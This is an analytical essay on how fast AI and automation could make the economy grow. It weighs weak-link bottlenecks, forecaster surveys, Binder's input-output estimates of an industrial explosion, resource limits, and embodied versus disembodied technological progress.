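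Some demand may shift to things that, by definition, machines can't supply. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects people whose basic needs are met to spend more on goods and services whose value depends on the person providing them. Live music and handmade furniture are plausible examples. He compares this shift with the movement of 40 per cent of American workers from farms to factories and offices. But it would slow growth only if people preferred human work strongly enough to keep paying for it as machine-made alternatives became better and cheaper.

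### What past automation suggests

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of weak links to AI in a 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, growth can stay steady even when nearly everything is automated, because spending moves to the remaining human tasks. As Jones and Tonetti note, growth can also explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

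In the 2023 debate, Clancy gave a simplified version of the argument as it applies to research. Inventing something takes many tasks, and none of them can be skipped. Each year machines start doing 1 per cent of the tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the rest, which therefore get about 1 per cent more labour. But new ideas become harder to find, so each task takes 1 per cent more hours. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 per cent. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or if machines take over every task.

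Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century well. Machines replaced dockers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, yet US growth never rose sharply. Besiroglu replied that those machines each did a narrow job and often required costly changes to everything around them, while general AI could take over many tasks at once. He also expected investors to put money into whatever was still slow, since prices would be highest there. Clancy answered that rising wages had made such investment profitable for a century without raising the growth rate.

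The historical record supports Clancy's view, but it contains no example of a machine that could learn most jobs. He and Besiroglu therefore disagreed mainly about how much we can infer from the past. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu gave a 65 per cent chance that growth would reach at least ten times its past rate and stay there for a decade. Clancy gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance. By the end, Besiroglu considered anything between 25 and 75 per cent reasonable.

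To estimate the effects of past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 essential tasks in each of several American industries and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task during the past century. They combined the answers with official data on output, capital and labour. Productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster on tasks done by machines than on tasks done by people. Without new automation after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

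This is good evidence for weak links, since better machines on the old tasks would have achieved little by themselves. But the evidence depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation had really been half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines across private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They also used the results to simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth in income per person rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Jones raised the 2040 figure to 13 per cent in his May slides. In this scenario, incomes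 become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The faster simulation weakens the case for single-digit growth, because it includes weak links and still reaches double-digit growth in about 15 years. But its timetable is already too early, because it starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 per cent, roughly twice what the United States has achieved since then.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some work for decades, such as calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if 5 per cent of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

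Bayesian Investor, a blogger who attended one of Charles Jones's talks, replies in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that general-purpose robots would remove these weak links. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040, limited by things such as energy rather than labour. The reply is logically sound, since the elasticity hardly matters if every sector improves together. But the predicted dates rest largely on how fast AI has improved at cognitive tasks and on the assumption that physical work will follow the same pattern.

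### The cost of replacing old equipment

Even an economy with no permanent weak links would need time to rebuild itself. Benjamin Jones argues that growth of 30 per cent a year would almost certainly require entirely new equipment. The move from horses to aeroplanes, for example, eliminated most stables and coach drivers and required new airports, suppliers and trained crews. At 30 per cent, productivity doubles in under three years, so people would have to replace much of what they had built long before it wore out.

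He also expects resistance. If something better made aeroplanes obsolete, airlines and pilots would lose money and would probably ask governments to block it. Most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology, where consumption is 5 to 100 times lower than in the richest economies. Many of the obstacles there are political, and better science doesn't remove them.

More machines may not always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars would save the driver's labour, but adding more of them wouldn't get anybody across town faster and might cause traffic jams. Making trips much faster would require inventing a new way to travel and then building the vehicles and routes for it.

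Davidson replied that output could rise enormously with little new infrastructure. He gave the example of people who consume more than a million dollars' worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. Bringing everybody up to that level in 18 years would mean growth of roughly 30 per cent a year. The example is weak support for his claim about infrastructure, because people that rich tend to own large houses and travel a lot, and providing the same for eight billion people would take a vast amount of building.

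Davidson's examples of services are more persuasive. AI could give everyone expert medical advice, teaching and legal help through devices they already own, and could guide less skilled workers through difficult jobs. He accepts that spending would eventually shift away from services that became abundant, but he thinks the gains before then could be very large. Their size would depend on how much of people's spending such services could replace.

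Clancy predicted that delays would come from "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need a season to grow, drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress, and new buildings need planning permission. Some work, such as advertising against a rival, mostly cancels itself out, however well AI does it. Besiroglu thought that running experiments in parallel could shorten many waits. For example, launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year would speed up learning, though it would require many more rockets. Clancy agreed that no single obstacle was decisive, but his argument depended on their combined effect.

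### Doubts about the growth models

Hammond also criticises the growth models. Growth accelerates only if b (the share of production that output can expand) and r (the return to research) add up to more than 1, so a small change in either can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Hammond expects r to fall from the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. If r fell to 0.1, b would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate. Machines would then need to do work that now earns about 86 per cent of all wages, compared with 54 per cent when r is 0.32.

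He supports this with evidence that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. But the 0.32 figure comes from the same evidence, so it already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. His stronger claim, that returns will keep falling, is possible but unproven. It is also a stronger objection to accelerating growth than to fast growth, because fully automated labour would allow steady growth even without research gains.

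He also objects that growth can compound within one company without compounding across the whole economy. In his example, a pizzeria that sells more pizzas can invest more in making them better, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may be of little use in making those. This objection is weaker for AI that can learn both trades than for a specialised machine.

Hammond also asks who would consume the output of explosive growth. A rich person can own dozens of cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, he expects they would end up with the equivalent of China's empty cities. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, discusses the writer Martin Ford's related argument that workers who lose their wages can no longer buy what the machines make. Hammond regards general shortages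 of demand as temporary, and governments could respond by giving people money. But such a policy would take time to agree, and firms might delay investment until they knew who their customers would be.

Hammond expects AI to bring a period of faster growth that eventually settles down. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent a year.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of US GDP growth, and then for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress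 in AI by 2030.

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual growth for the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
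|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median growth forecast came close to 10 per cent, even among AI experts told to assume rapid progress. Individual forecasts varied widely, and some experts predicted growth well above 10 per cent. The sample may not be representative, since only about 3 per cent of the economists and AI experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. AI has advanced since February 2026, but this matters less for the rapid scenario, which already assumed robots far more capable than today's.

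The survey casts doubt on the blogger's view that the dispute is almost entirely about when capable robots will arrive. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would exist. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a sceptic likewise suggests that the two camps differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. However, the survey's scenarios described what AI could do, and the instructions told participants to consider that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use, so the low forecasts don't necessarily mean that economists think a fully automated economy would grow by only 3.5 per cent.

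## The case that automated industry could double every year or two

Supporters of a third position think growth is slow because workers are scarce. If AI and robots could do all the work, industry could copy both its factories and its workers without any further inventions.

This argument is about steel, power stations and machine tools, so it addresses the sceptics' objections more directly than forecasts of compressed scientific progress can.

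### An economy with one product

In a simple model, an economy's only product is a general-purpose machine, and machines do all the work. Every 300 machines make 100 new ones a year, a capital-output ratio of 3, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year. If the owners put every new machine to work, a stock of 300 gains 100 machines and loses 15, rising to 385 in a year. The economy then grows 28 per cent a year and doubles in 2.8 years. If the owners put only half the new machines to work and people consume the rest, growth falls to 12 per cent and doubling takes a little over six years.

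Growth = share reinvested / capital-output ratio − depreciation

Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant, A, times capital, K, with no diminishing returns. In a critique for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond traces the best-known forecasts of explosive growth to such models.

Even if all output is reinvested, growth of 28 per cent a year falls just short of explosive. But the ratio of 3 between capital and yearly output is an average over different kinds of capital. For example, a fifth of output might be machinery and buildings for industry, which need 1 dollar of capital for each dollar of yearly output. The rest, which is housing, shopping and everything else that serves people directly, would need 3.50 dollars. The average would still be 3, but an economy that made only the industrial goods would grow by 95 per cent a year.

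### Input-output tables and the Von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated this effect for the real economy. His 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, draws on input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, cover the electricity, ore and machining it needs. Binder combined the tables with data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

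The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.) But the forecast covered only five years, in an economy that still depended on human workers.

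In a growing economy, each industry's output has to cover three needs: what other industries use up, what replaces worn-out capital, and what goes into new capacity. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ux + Wx + gCx

Here x is the list of all industries' outputs. U, W and C are tables of what each industry needs per dollar of its own output. U covers the materials and services it uses up, W the replacement of worn-out capital, and C the capital it holds. Only one mix of outputs lets every industry grow at the same rate with nothing left over. That rate, g, is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In the one-machine economy U is 0, W is 0.15 and C is 3, so g is 0.85/3, or 28 per cent.

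Binder's figures are much higher because the mix that grows fastest looks nothing like today's economy.

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries make about a tenth of American output now and would make more than three fifths in the fastest-growing mix. Robots would account for 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Prices would change a lot during the shift, so Binder warns against reading the shares too literally.

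The results are similar for most other rich countries. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data, assuming free labour and today's working hours. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

### Binder's calculation step by step

Binder's main results assume "emergency" utilisation, meaning that plants run around the clock as they might in wartime and stop only for things like maintenance. Many plants now stand idle at night and at weekends, so running them continuously gets more output from the same equipment. The table shows how his estimate falls as he adds costs and delays. His rates compound continuously because new machines start making others at once. A rate of 0.85 therefore means growth of 134 per cent over a year.

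| What the estimate includes | Rate per year | Growth over a full year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 101% | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 38% | 2.2 years |

Replacing people costs little in this model. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Full-size humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Binder expects mass production to make them far cheaper because they use much the same parts as cars. He bases the robots' computing needs on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of how much computation matches a human brain.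 On that basis, $425,000 of data centre capacity replaces about 130 workers.

However, Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the true cost could be much higher or lower. In Binder's calculations, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18, though he writes that even a rise of this size would have no significant effect on growth.

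Delays matter because an unfinished factory produces nothing. If the economy grows at 0.8 a year, it expands fivefold during a two-year project. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout a project, so a six-month average corresponds to about a year of building. If the average wait for structures were two years, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48, even before allowing for costlier mining.

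Consumption causes the largest drop, from 0.59 to 0.32. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a society would save at very high returns, which implies that people would reinvest roughly half of output, compared with about a fifth today. He thinks competition would push them towards this, because a company or country that reinvested less than its rivals would soon be much smaller. If people saved that much but factories kept today's working hours, the final rate would be 0.23, or 26 per cent over a full year, which is slightly too slow to count as explosive.

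### Metals, oil and electricity

Miners usually work the best deposits first, so a growing economy has to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimated how much more mining equipment each tonne would require in a larger economy using today's methods.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times as much equipment | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
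| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (for magnets) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Copper is probably the most important constraint among the metals. The average ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. If the economy were ten times its present size, miners would be working ore with around 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate mineral grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could avoid much of this by switching to aluminium, which is plentiful. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Binder finds that costlier metals reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

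Oil is scarcer. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels, and roughly 1.5 trillion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that about 500 billion of the barrels already burned went into building the capital that exists today. He estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel people would burn for other purposes in the meantime. Growing it fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, far more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

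A fast-growing economy would therefore need to run mostly on electricity from other sources, and this slows growth more than Binder's main table suggests. His allowance for costlier mining and energy lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. In a separate calculation using projected 2030 costs, he gets 0.68 for an economy that runs on solar panels without storage, 0.50 with nuclear power, and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, which wouldn't be enough to run a factory through the night. If delays and consumption then reduced the nuclear and battery rates by the same proportions as in the main table, growth would be roughly 23 to 26 per cent a year. Better solar panels and batteries would raise this, and Binder expects costs to keep falling. In his essay he accepts that electrification at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one, before accounting for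 consumption.

### Starting from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy would first have to build those industries, and the earlier example with two kinds of goods shows why growth would start slowly. Total output is 100, of which 80 is consumer goods and 20 is industrial goods. Of those 20, 14 replace worn-out capital in the consumer industries and 1 replaces it in industry itself, leaving only 5 for expansion. The table shows what happens if all the surplus goes into making more industrial goods while consumption stays at 80.

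| Year | Industrial goods | Consumer goods | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | |
| 1 | 25 | 80 | 105 | 5% |
| 2 | 35 | 80 | 115 | 9% |
| 3 | 54 | 80 | 134 | 17% |
| 4 | 91 | 80 | 171 | 28% |
| 5 | 163 | 80 | 243 | 42% |
| 6 | 304 | 80 | 384 | 58% |

The first doubling takes about four and a half years and the second less than two. People are no better off in the sixth year than at the start, because all the extra output is industrial equipment. They could then begin to shift some of that output to homes and consumer goods.

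In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the US economy, divided into 71 industries, could move from its current mix of industries to the fastest-growing one. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and invests, and never lets consumption fall below today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they are small now and the new economy needs so much of them. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries to grow because they are already large and power stations take a lot of capital.

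Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy's size, since everything needs energy. These are his results with factories and other capital in use around the clock:

| Assumptions | Utilities double after | Average growth until then | Utilities quadruple after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption stays fixed, no construction delay | 2.4 years | 33% a year | 3.8 years |
| Half of output saved, half-year delay | 4.3 years | 17% a year | 6.6 years |
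| 30% of output saved, one-year delay | 6.7 years | 11% a year | More than 10 years |

In the essay, Binder summarises this as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. Utilities would grow by an extraordinary average of 26 per cent a year over those six years. The last row of the table is much closer to what sceptics expect. Even with every task automated from the first day, utilities would grow by less than 15 per cent a year on average over the first decade.

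Binder finds that demolishing unneeded buildings and reusing their parts would save a few months at most. The United States has about 50 trillion dollars of fixed assets, but most of them serve people's current needs, and a house contains little that a factory can use. Binder also expects the early boom to raise the prices of physical goods, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factories might hire more people for a while.

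### Growth before the robots arrive

AI might raise output a good deal before robots are ready, by directing human workers. This is the first of three stages that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In the second, robots take over physical work and build more robots. In the third, which they call nanotechnology, very small machines assemble products nearly as fast as physics allows.

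Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers with phones or body sensors would get constant advice from AI. This might double their productivity, since the best workers in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning could bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best, which are about 3 times as productive as average. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying the three gains gives a factor of 12, which they round to 10.

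The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, because the best firms tend to employ better workers. Those firms may also have better equipment, which other firms would have to buy. By the growth-accounting formula, doubling the number of workers without adding tools or buildings would raise output by only 62 per cent. If workers and firms also each became 1.5 times as productive, output would rise about 3.7-fold in total. Over a decade, that is still 14 per cent a year, even without robots. But this would be a one-time rise, and growth would slow once firms had made the improvements.

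For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could double in number about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. One of their two methods uses data on US manufacturing. A year's value added there is about half the value of the sector's physical capital, so manufacturing could reproduce its capital in about two years, or faster if it ran day and night under AI management. The figure is close to Binder's but doesn't independently support his result, because they thank him and a colleague for suggesting the approach.

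Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, since manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Judging by other industries, the cost of making a robot might halve after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, and that would double their growth rate. Animals give some idea of how fast the third stage might go, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling. An animal that grows from food is only a loose guide to a machine that needs refined metals and chips. Davidson and Hadshar call their whole analysis a rough research note.

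### What the case depends on

Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that growth in the GATE model was still explosive around the point of full automation even after researchers added three obstacles: firms that invest too little in AI research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who can't change jobs. Binder concludes that the usual forecast of slow growth is "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen".

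Binder's own work doesn't estimate when an industrial explosion will happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder is open about this, and wrote in his August essay that current AI was not close to AGI and that he had tried and failed to automate his own job.

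He does argue that full automation of office work would soon lead to full automation of physical work. An AI system able to do every remote job, from engineering to animation, would understand space and movement well enough to control a robot. The hardware already exists. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s and now perform surgery through machines. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled work under a capable controller. But as Binder notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so the examples don't show that machines can match a person's speed or cost on an ordinary building site. The current robots he mentions can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

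#### Tasks that only people can do

Binder's growth rates don't require AI to replace every worker. Making machinery hardly depends on doctors, lawyers or babysitters, so the rising cost of human services wouldn't stop physical output from growing. If people still had to do one industrial task in 20, he argues, workers from the other 19 could move to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

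This reply is strong if machines can do all but a few tasks and displaced workers can do the rest. If one task in four still needed people, output could grow at most fourfold, a limit that an economy doubling every two years would reach in four years. The remaining tasks might also be the hardest to learn, such as repairing unusual faults. How much these weak links matter depends on how many there are when the boom begins.

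#### Slow adoption and regulation

Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion but not prevent it. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference. That is a reasonable answer to whether the explosion would ever happen, but a weaker one to whether growth would keep pace with a century of technological progress in five to ten years. A delay of a few years could take up most of that period.

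He expects regulation to slow deployment too, but doubts that governments could stop it everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in the next, and a country that refused them would fall behind those that allowed them. In a simple version of his transition model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of GDP into a separate automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent. Even a small permissive region could therefore matter eventually. However, this assumes the region can make or buy everything it needs from the start, and seven extra years is a long delay for anyone who expects explosive growth within a decade.

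#### What the tables measure

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. He argues that prices would change too much for GDP to mean much, and that physical output is the better guide to military power and material abundance. This makes his figures hard to compare with other forecasts, and his 80 per cent is not a forecast of GDP growth.

The most recent detailed tables describe the economy of 2017. Binder considers them conservative, because companies designed their production methods around human workers and could redesign them for machines. But the tables record averages, so he has to assume that an industry can expand enormously at today's average cost. The transition model also groups the economy into 71 broad industries, so it could miss a shortage of one specialised product, such as advanced chips. Binder also assumes a planner who never builds the wrong factory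 or has to wait for a permit.

#### Homes, streets and sewers

The fastest-growing economy also builds very little that people would live in or use. Binder's capital stock includes 4.9 trillion dollars of highways and 1.5 trillion dollars of water and sewage systems, but he assigns them to industries according to how much transport and utilities each one buys, so new factories get the roads and pipes they need. The homes, residential streets and household sewers of a richer population would count as consumption, which is zero in this calculation.

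Consumer goods take far more capital to produce than machinery does. In the example with two kinds of goods, suppose people consume half of output and reinvest the rest. The economy then needs 2.25 dollars of capital for each dollar of output and grows by 17 per cent a year. If consumer goods took as little capital as industrial goods, the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year at the same rate of saving.

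Binder's transition model partly deals with this, because it assumes that extra consumption follows today's pattern of spending. With half of output saved and a half-year delay, the second doubling of utilities still takes only 2.3 years. But infrastructure that suits rapid growth may not suit households. The summary of Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* lists as one of its topics why cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. A factory that pays for itself in a year can be flimsy, but households need sewers and apartment blocks that last for decades.

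## How much capital the new technology would need

If people still do much of the work, growth depends less on how fast machines can copy themselves than on whether new knowledge can raise output before anyone builds the equipment to use it.

Economists divide technological progress into two kinds. Disembodied progress is new knowledge that immediately raises the output of existing equipment and workers, such as a better schedule for a fleet of delivery vans. Embodied progress raises output only after people install new equipment or structures that contain the technology. An airline, for example, gains nothing from a more efficient engine until it buys one. A century of disembodied progress could make a country several times richer almost immediately, but if the progress were embodied, the country would have to replace most of its equipment and structures.

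### Old machines and new ones

Robert Solow modelled both disembodied progress and progress embodied in new equipment. His growth-accounting method of 1957 treats all progress as disembodied, so a rise in its technology term, A, improves a forty-year-old loom as much as a new one. Solow himself found this hard to believe. In 1960 he complained that it was as if all progress were "something like time-and-motion study", when most innovations plainly need new equipment (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001, *Accounting for Growth*).

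His 1960 model tracks capital by vintage, meaning the year in which somebody made it. Each vintage is better than the last, and a machine never improves once it is in place. In a simple version, the capital stock changes each year as follows:

Change in capital = investment × q − depreciation

Here q is the amount of useful capital that a given amount of spending buys. If engineers double q, the same spending buys twice as much capital, but a higher q adds no capital if nobody invests.

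A higher q also means cheaper capital goods, so economists can estimate embodied progress from prices. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that after the Second World War, the price of American equipment fell by about 4 per cent a year relative to consumer goods. At that rate, the relative price halves every 17 years.

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used this approach to split postwar US growth between the two kinds of progress, and concluded that embodied progress accounts for most of it. With the same method, Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute 63 per cent of growth to better equipment and 35 per cent to disembodied progress. Their formula is

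Growth = (disembodied progress + 0.17 × embodied progress) / 0.7

where 0.17 is the share of income that goes to the owners of equipment and 0.7 is labour's share. They estimate disembodied progress at 0.38 per cent a year, which adds about 0.5 percentage points to growth. Embodied progress of 4 per cent adds about 1.0.

Suppose that a century of both kinds of progress arrives evenly over ten years, and people keep investing the same share of output. In a rough simulation using these figures, with equipment wearing out at about 12 per cent a year and buildings at about 6 per cent, output per hour almost triples over the decade, growing by 11 per cent a year. The same progress spread over a century would have raised it about 4.5-fold. Output per hour ends up a third lower in the compressed case because the economy doesn't have time to accumulate the capital. Even this estimate is generous,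 since it assumes that the price of equipment falls to a fiftieth of its starting level within the decade.

The split between the two kinds is uncertain. Greenwood and Jovanovic found that properly accounting for improvements in equipment made the productivity slowdown after 1973 look worse, although computers were improving quickly. They suggest that firms needed years to adopt the new technology and learn to use it. In their simulation, embodied progress speeds up from 3.5 to 5 per cent a year, and labour productivity then stays below its old path for about 30 years. Without the need to learn, it catches up about ten years sooner.

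They base the lags on history. In one study they cite, 265 innovations took an average of 41 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual use. They also cite an estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on putting technologies to use as on research, partly because each invention happens once but every user has to pay for equipment and training. AI tutors might make the training much cheaper, but they would do less to reduce the cost of the equipment.

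Some progress needs no new equipment. The Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in the United States added no machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or almost 60 per cent in total.

### How American factories switched to electricity

The spread of electric motors shows how the two kinds of progress depend on each other. In 1900, two decades after the patent on the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!, which summarises a 1990 article by the historian Paul David. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that electricity's share of factory power was just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

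In an older factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which left the building and its layout largely unchanged. Later they gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and managers could alter one department without stopping the rest.

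The switch took decades mainly because the old factories still worked, and David and Wright argue that replacing them didn't pay, however good the new design was. Electricity from central power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. When firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year, after three decades below 1 per cent. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so the gains came from more than a few lucky inventions.

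Sceptics can point out that the knowledge had been available for about 40 years before most of the gain arrived, but the new factories also needed less capital for each unit of output, which supports the optimists. The capital-output ratio fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all of them between 1899 and 1909. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise found that electricity let industry get more output from each unit of capital and labour.

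Electricity wasn't the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing but by only about 22 per cent in the private economy as a whole.

David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares this delay with the slow payoff from computers. The comparison may be too pessimistic for a technology that offers much larger gains. An owner keeps an old plant running as long as its sales cover wages and materials. If new plants were several times as productive, they could pay much higher wages, and old plants would lose their workers and close. Owners would then want to replace them quickly, and the amount of new capital the economy could afford would limit the pace.

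### Two extreme cases

Two simple calculations show how much capital a century of progress might need. In both, output per worker eventually rises 7.2-fold, as it would in a century of growth at 2 per cent a year. Both assume that the number of workers stays the same, the capital stock starts at three times yearly output, and no capital wears out.

Suppose first that all progress is disembodied, and that capital's share of income is one third. Over an ordinary century, capital grows as fast as output, so

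7.2 = A × 7.2^(1/3)

This makes A equal to 7.2^(2/3), or about 3.7. If all the knowledge arrived overnight, output would rise 3.7-fold with the existing buildings and machines. The rest of the gain, a further factor of 1.9, would come only as more capital was built.

The capital would build up fairly quickly, because a quarter of the new output would be almost as large as the entire old output. If people invested that quarter, output would reach 6.5 times its starting level after ten years and 7.2 times after about 13. If the knowledge arrived evenly over the decade instead, output would reach about 5.5 times its starting level by the end of the decade, an average growth rate of more than 18 per cent a year.

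Now suppose that all progress is embodied and that capital and output stay in fixed proportions. A worker produces 1 unit a year with 3 units of old capital. With the new technology, the same worker would produce 7.2 units but would need 21.6 units of new capital. The old equipment becomes useless when the worker leaves it. The move therefore takes 21.6 units of capital and adds 6.2 units of output, or about 3.5 units of capital for each extra unit of output. This gives a simple rule:

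Growth = share of output invested / 3.5

An economy that invests 25 per cent of its output grows by about 7 per cent a year and takes 28 years to complete the century's rise. One that invests 45 per cent grows by about 13 per cent a year and takes 16 years. To finish in ten years, an economy would have to grow by 22 per cent a year and invest about 76 per cent of its output.

Depreciation makes all these results worse, especially when progress is embodied. If capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, a capital stock worth three times output needs replacements worth 15 per cent of output. An economy that invests 25 per cent of output then has only 10 per cent left for expansion once most of its equipment is new. Its growth would start at 7 per cent and fall to about 3 per cent, and the century's rise would take almost 50 years. Completing it in ten years would require investing about 85 per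 cent of output. If progress were disembodied and arrived evenly, output would still rise 4.9-fold in the decade.

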